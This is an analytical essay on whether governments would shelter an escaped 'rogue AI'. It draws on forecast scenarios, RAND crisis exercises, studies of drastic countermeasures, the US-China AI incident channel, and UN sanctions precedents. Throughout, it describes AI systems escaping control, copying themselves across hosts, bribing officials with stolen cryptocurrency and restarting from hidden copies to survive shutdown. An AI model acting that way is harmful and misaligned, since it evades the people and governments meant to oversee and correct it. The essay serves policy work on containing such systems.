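Governments might also want the AI's labour, or the business it brings to data centres. In the same scenario, many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, but some welcome the extra workers. One cloud company suspects that an escaped AI is running on its machines but doesn't report it, because the authorities would probably confiscate the AI without compensation. A poor country would have a similar complaint if other governments asked it to close a profitable data centre, and those governments could respond by paying for the loss.

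A government on bad terms with the United States might protect a rogue AI mainly because Washington wanted it gone, especially if the AI attacked American targets and left the government's own systems alone. If American sanctions already covered most of the country's trade, further sanctions would do little additional harm.

An AI with stolen cryptocurrency could bribe a general or provincial governor to keep the police away from one data centre, without winning over the whole government. This protection is fragile, because officials lose their posts and someone else can offer them more.

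A government might also not believe the AI was dangerous. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November 2026, called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". A government under American pressure to shut down an AI could quote him. If the United States had also been restricting that government's access to chips, the government might suspect the warning was a pretext for holding its country back.

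### Why it might refuse

The most obvious reason for a state to refuse is fear of the AI. A human fugitive depends on the state that shelters him, which can arrest him at any time. An AI with copies in other countries would depend on its host much less, and the host's power grid and ministry networks would be among the easiest systems for it to reach. The government could keep the AI on isolated machines, but then the AI could not hack or trade for its host.

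China, which has far more computing power than most possible hosts, says it shares this fear. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), President Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Such statements are easy to make at a summit, and they don't show what China would do with an AI that attacked only China's rivals.

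A government could also get most of the benefits without sheltering a rogue AI. It could run an open-weight model under its own control, since the best of these are only months behind closed models at hacking. It could even copy the rogue AI's weights, run the copy with its own instructions and switch the original off. The original would be worth protecting only if it had something the government couldn't easily reproduce, such as money, stolen secrets or working access to foreign networks. This is a good reason to doubt that states would compete to host a rogue AI, although a state that kept its own copy would create a different problem for everyone else.

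A state that sheltered a rogue AI could face retaliation through sanctions, cyberattacks or an air strike on the data centre. This threat would most deter governments with a lot to lose, which often also have the most chips and electricity to offer. North Korea has little legal trade left to cut off, but it also has few accelerators and an unreliable electricity supply. China has plenty of chips and power, but sanctions could hurt its enormous export trade. The states most willing to host a large AI might therefore be able to run only a fraction of it. A small AI that needed only a few servers would have a much wider choice of hosts.

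### Legal protection in a friendly country

The Global Drafts essay *The Fugitive Model* suggests that an AI might get legal protection instead of secret help. Countries that compete for investment could let autonomous agents own property and sign contracts, as they already let companies do. If such an AI were incorporated in a friendly country, shutting it down from abroad could cause a diplomatic incident. The essay notes that in 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option". It also says that no state has offered an AI this kind of refuge.

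The comparison with companies has some weaknesses. A tax haven can register thousands of firms at one address, but an AI needs accelerators and electricity to run. If it registered in one country and rented machines in another, a court in the second country could still order the machines' owner to turn them off. Registration would also help the states imposing sanctions, because a registered body with a name and assets would be much easier to put on a sanctions list than an unregistered program.

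Ånestrand expects governments to hunt rogue AIs, though some countries welcome them. Governments worldwide set up teams to track the AIs and build systems to monitor computing, and American and Chinese AIs help their own countries' allies. Governments can't remove every rogue AI without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful. After a far more capable system escapes in October 2027, the United States and China cooperate closely and eventually negotiate a settlement that gives that system's successor territory in space.

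The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if governments treat rogue AIs differently depending on what they do. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70 per cent of rogue AIs in November 2026 are trying to make money and 3 per cent have destructive goals, but most of the effort to stop rogue AIs goes into the 3 per cent. A country could fairly easily shelter an AI that was quietly making money, partly because nobody else would be trying very hard to shut it down. An AI that had attacked hospitals or power stations would need a state's protection more, but would have more trouble getting it.

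### What American players chose in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played senior advisers to the president and had two hours to respond to a crisis called Robot Insurgency.

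In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, and they thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for that help.

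A state that sheltered the AI would complicate this choice, because it would be neither the attacker nor a partner. The players did not have to deal with a government that refused to switch off an AI it had not launched. Such a government could claim that someone had hijacked its machines, which might be true at first. Investigators who traced an attack to servers in a country might also blame a government that did not know the AI was there, and threats could then make that government less willing to help.

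In every run, the players said that a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, would help them coordinate a response to a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. These two aims can conflict, because military moves meant to deter China could look like preparations for an attack.

The participants in these exercises may not have chosen what governments would. All of them played on the American side, so nobody played a Russian or Iranian minister deciding whether the AI was worth protecting. The four groups also followed nearly the same script, and nine of the twelve players in one group were junior analysts. The results are more useful for showing which decisions depend on attribution than for predicting who would shelter an AI.

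### Acting without the host government's consent

If a government refused to cooperate, others might try to act without it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

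Unilateral nuclear action against a rogue AI could go very badly. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 explosions, and ordinary buildings might still protect much of the equipment inside. Unless warned beforehand, other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

An AI that depended on one sheltering state would have fewer data centres to attack. Vermeer assumes the United States would have enough weapons to strike all of a single nation's data centres. But it would be attacking a state that might have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and the AI could also have copies elsewhere.

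Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. Gruetzemacher's response plan includes several, such as shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions before resorting to wider power cuts. Gruetzemacher warns that even these steps work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. A state that sheltered the AI would put that infrastructure out of other governments' reach. They could still cut the country's network links from outside, but this would also disconnect everyone else there.

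The five survival dependencies in Gruetzemacher's plan also suggest what a patron could provide. Almost any government could offer an AI a data centre, a network and electricity. Very few could also offer advanced production facilities and large numbers of autonomous robots, and no country makes leading accelerators without foreign equipment or materials. Most patrons could therefore help an AI survive but could not make it independent of the outside world.

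### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to create something like the back channel that RAND's players wanted. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, in statements that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

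On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as a proposal that the two governments were still developing. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round of the dialogue in September, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News.

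Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Such an understanding might make it more awkward for either country to adopt a rogue AI as a weapon, but it would not stop a third country from doing so.

A channel for warnings would help most with accidental shelter, where a government leaves an AI running because it doesn't know the AI is there or misunderstands who sent it. The published wording does not oblige either country to switch off an AI, refuse to protect it or let in foreign investigators. The two governments may also have little to report. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to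 tell the government about safety incidents, and that China divides oversight among several agencies. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach, so a hotline could not have carried a warning sooner.

The dispute over chips could also make Chinese officials doubt an American warning about a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had tightened its restrictions only days before the Shenzhen meeting and that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. If American officials then asked China to shut down a large group of accelerators, Chinese officials would want good evidence that a rogue AI was running on them.

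### Governments that sheltered wanted people

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on three governments in the 1990s for refusing to hand over people wanted for terrorism. Resolutions 748 and 883 applied to Libya, 1054 and 1070 to Sudan, and 1267 and 1333 to the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan.

| Government | Demand | UN measures | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie | Flight ban and arms embargo from April 1992; partial asset freeze and limits on oil equipment from December 1993 | Almost seven years | Libya handed over both men in April 1999 |
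| Sudan | Hand over three suspects in the 1995 attempt to kill Egypt's president | Limits on diplomats and officials' travel from May 1996; a flight ban that never took effect | Over five years | Sudan never handed them over; the UN lifted sanctions in September 2001 |
| Taliban | Hand over Osama bin Laden | Flight ban and asset freeze from November 1999; arms embargo from January 2001 | Almost two years before the American invasion | The Taliban refused and lost power in late 2001 |

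Sanctions on Libya seem to have worked, but the governments behind them also made concessions. The United States and Britain had insisted on trying the Lockerbie suspects in one of their own countries. In August 1998 they accepted a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and the Security Council promised to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived. The UN Secretary-General also assured Libya that the trial was not meant to undermine its government.

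The coalition against Libya was weakening by then. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe how Libya stirred up opposition to the sanctions in the Organisation of African Unity and the Arab League. In June 1998 African leaders decided that their countries would stop observing the flight ban unless the dispute moved towards a trial in a neutral country. Low oil prices and an Islamist revolt at home gave Colonel Gaddafi further reasons to settle. Sanctions probably made the deal worth having, but they may not have been enough without a demand that was easier to meet.

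Sudan's government said it could not find the three suspects. The measures against it were mild because Council members worried about how a flight ban would affect aid deliveries. Egypt and Ethiopia, the countries most directly wronged, supported lifting the sanctions, which ended with the suspects still missing.

Sudan did press a different guest, Osama bin Laden, to leave, and he went to Afghanistan in May 1996, the month the sanctions began. Some credit the UN for this, but the United States, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had all been pressing Sudan separately, and its leaders wanted better relations with them. The result was also far from a success, because bin Laden moved to a country where the sanctioning states had less influence and planned the attacks of September 2001 from there.

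The Taliban had little foreign trade or money abroad for sanctions to cut off, and they could get supplies through Pakistan. Bin Laden gave them money and fighters for their civil war. Their leader, Mullah Omar, also presented the refusal to hand over bin Laden as a religious duty to protect a guest. Each of these could explain the refusal, and the case doesn't show which mattered most. A war eventually removed the Taliban from power, but bin Laden escaped.

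These three cases overrepresent governments that resist handing people over, because cases where a government quietly gives someone up never reach the Security Council. One handover in three therefore can't be used as a success rate. Sudan itself had handed the terrorist known as Carlos the Jackal to France in 1994, without any UN sanctions.

### Guests and weapons programmes

These cases fit a sheltered AI better than the sanctions over the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes do. A government that builds its own weapons usually thinks its security depends on them. A guest is often worth less to it, and it can give one up without changing its whole defence policy. Gaddafi, for example, surrendered two suspects and stayed in power for another 12 years. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands, which suggests that a request to hand over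 a particular guest is more likely to succeed than a broader one.

This advantage would shrink as the government came to rely on the AI. If the AI ran the country's cyber operations or much of its economy, giving it up would be almost as great a loss as giving up a weapons programme. Other governments therefore have good reason to make their demand early, while the AI is new to the country and few officials in the ministries would defend it.

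A state can't hand over a copied AI the way it can hand over a person. Once the two Libyans were in the Netherlands, Libya no longer had them. A government that surrendered every machine a rogue AI had used might still keep a copy of its weights, or an official might secretly keep one. Gruetzemacher warns that surviving copies could restart when governments relax their countermeasures, which gives the sanctioning states a reason not to relax them. If the host's rulers expect this, they will doubt that handing anything over would end the sanctions, and they will have less reason to comply.

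The senders could reduce the problem by demanding things they can check. They could ask the host to shut down a named data centre, surrender the AI's money, passwords and records, and admit inspectors. A leftover copy of the weights would be much less useful without the money and records. Relief could follow the example of Libya, where the UN suspended its sanctions in 1999 but kept some pressure on the country by not formally lifting them until 2003. Suspending sanctions on a host would similarly let the senders respond if a copy reappeared, although they would need evidence that it came from the former host.

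But inspectors would face some of the difficulties they had in Iraq, and a file is much easier to hide than a missile factory. A government that had deleted everything could not prove it.

A state that said it couldn't find every copy of an AI would also be more believable than Sudan was when it said it couldn't find three men, because the claim may well be true. And expulsion would achieve even less than it did with bin Laden, because an AI could copy itself to a new host country while remaining in the old one.

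### What the senders would regain

Once a state shelters an AI, much of the evidence about sanctioned states applies again. The AI's main machines are inside known borders, so customs officers can look for shipments and satellites can photograph the buildings. Export controls can name the country, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips would already limit what a state such as Russia or Iran could rent abroad for the AI through the state's own firms.

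The senders could also put pressure on people in the host state, such as ministers with bank accounts and business owners who want to export. As with any state, the share of the host's trade that the senders control would help to predict whether it gave in, as would the character of its leaders. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that rulers who expect to lose power soon, or fear for their lives if they comply, are more willing to gamble. Such rulers might also be the most tempted by an AI that promised to keep them in office.

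Broad sanctions on the host state would again put civilians at risk. Its government could blame foreigners for the hardship and present the AI as something the nation was defending.

A host state would also bring its own helpers, since traders in neighbouring countries could make money by supplying it. Early's research suggests that such trade can undermine American sanctions. A host that expected sanctions could also buy accelerators and spare parts in advance. Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise those imposing sanctions to prepare early and act quickly, before the target can stockpile.

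Libya, Sudan and the Taliban had no permanent member of the Security Council willing to veto sanctions on their behalf. Russia or China might veto sanctions on a state it supported that sheltered a rogue AI, and could veto any sanctions on itself. The countries seeking sanctions would then have to rely on a coalition, which would have less legal authority over companies outside its member states.

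The states imposing sanctions would also need to be faster than they were with Libya, which took seven years to hand over two suspects. Unlike those suspects, a sheltered AI might copy itself and improve during the negotiations, so these states would need to keep its host short of AI accelerators throughout, even if they expected the host to give in eventually.
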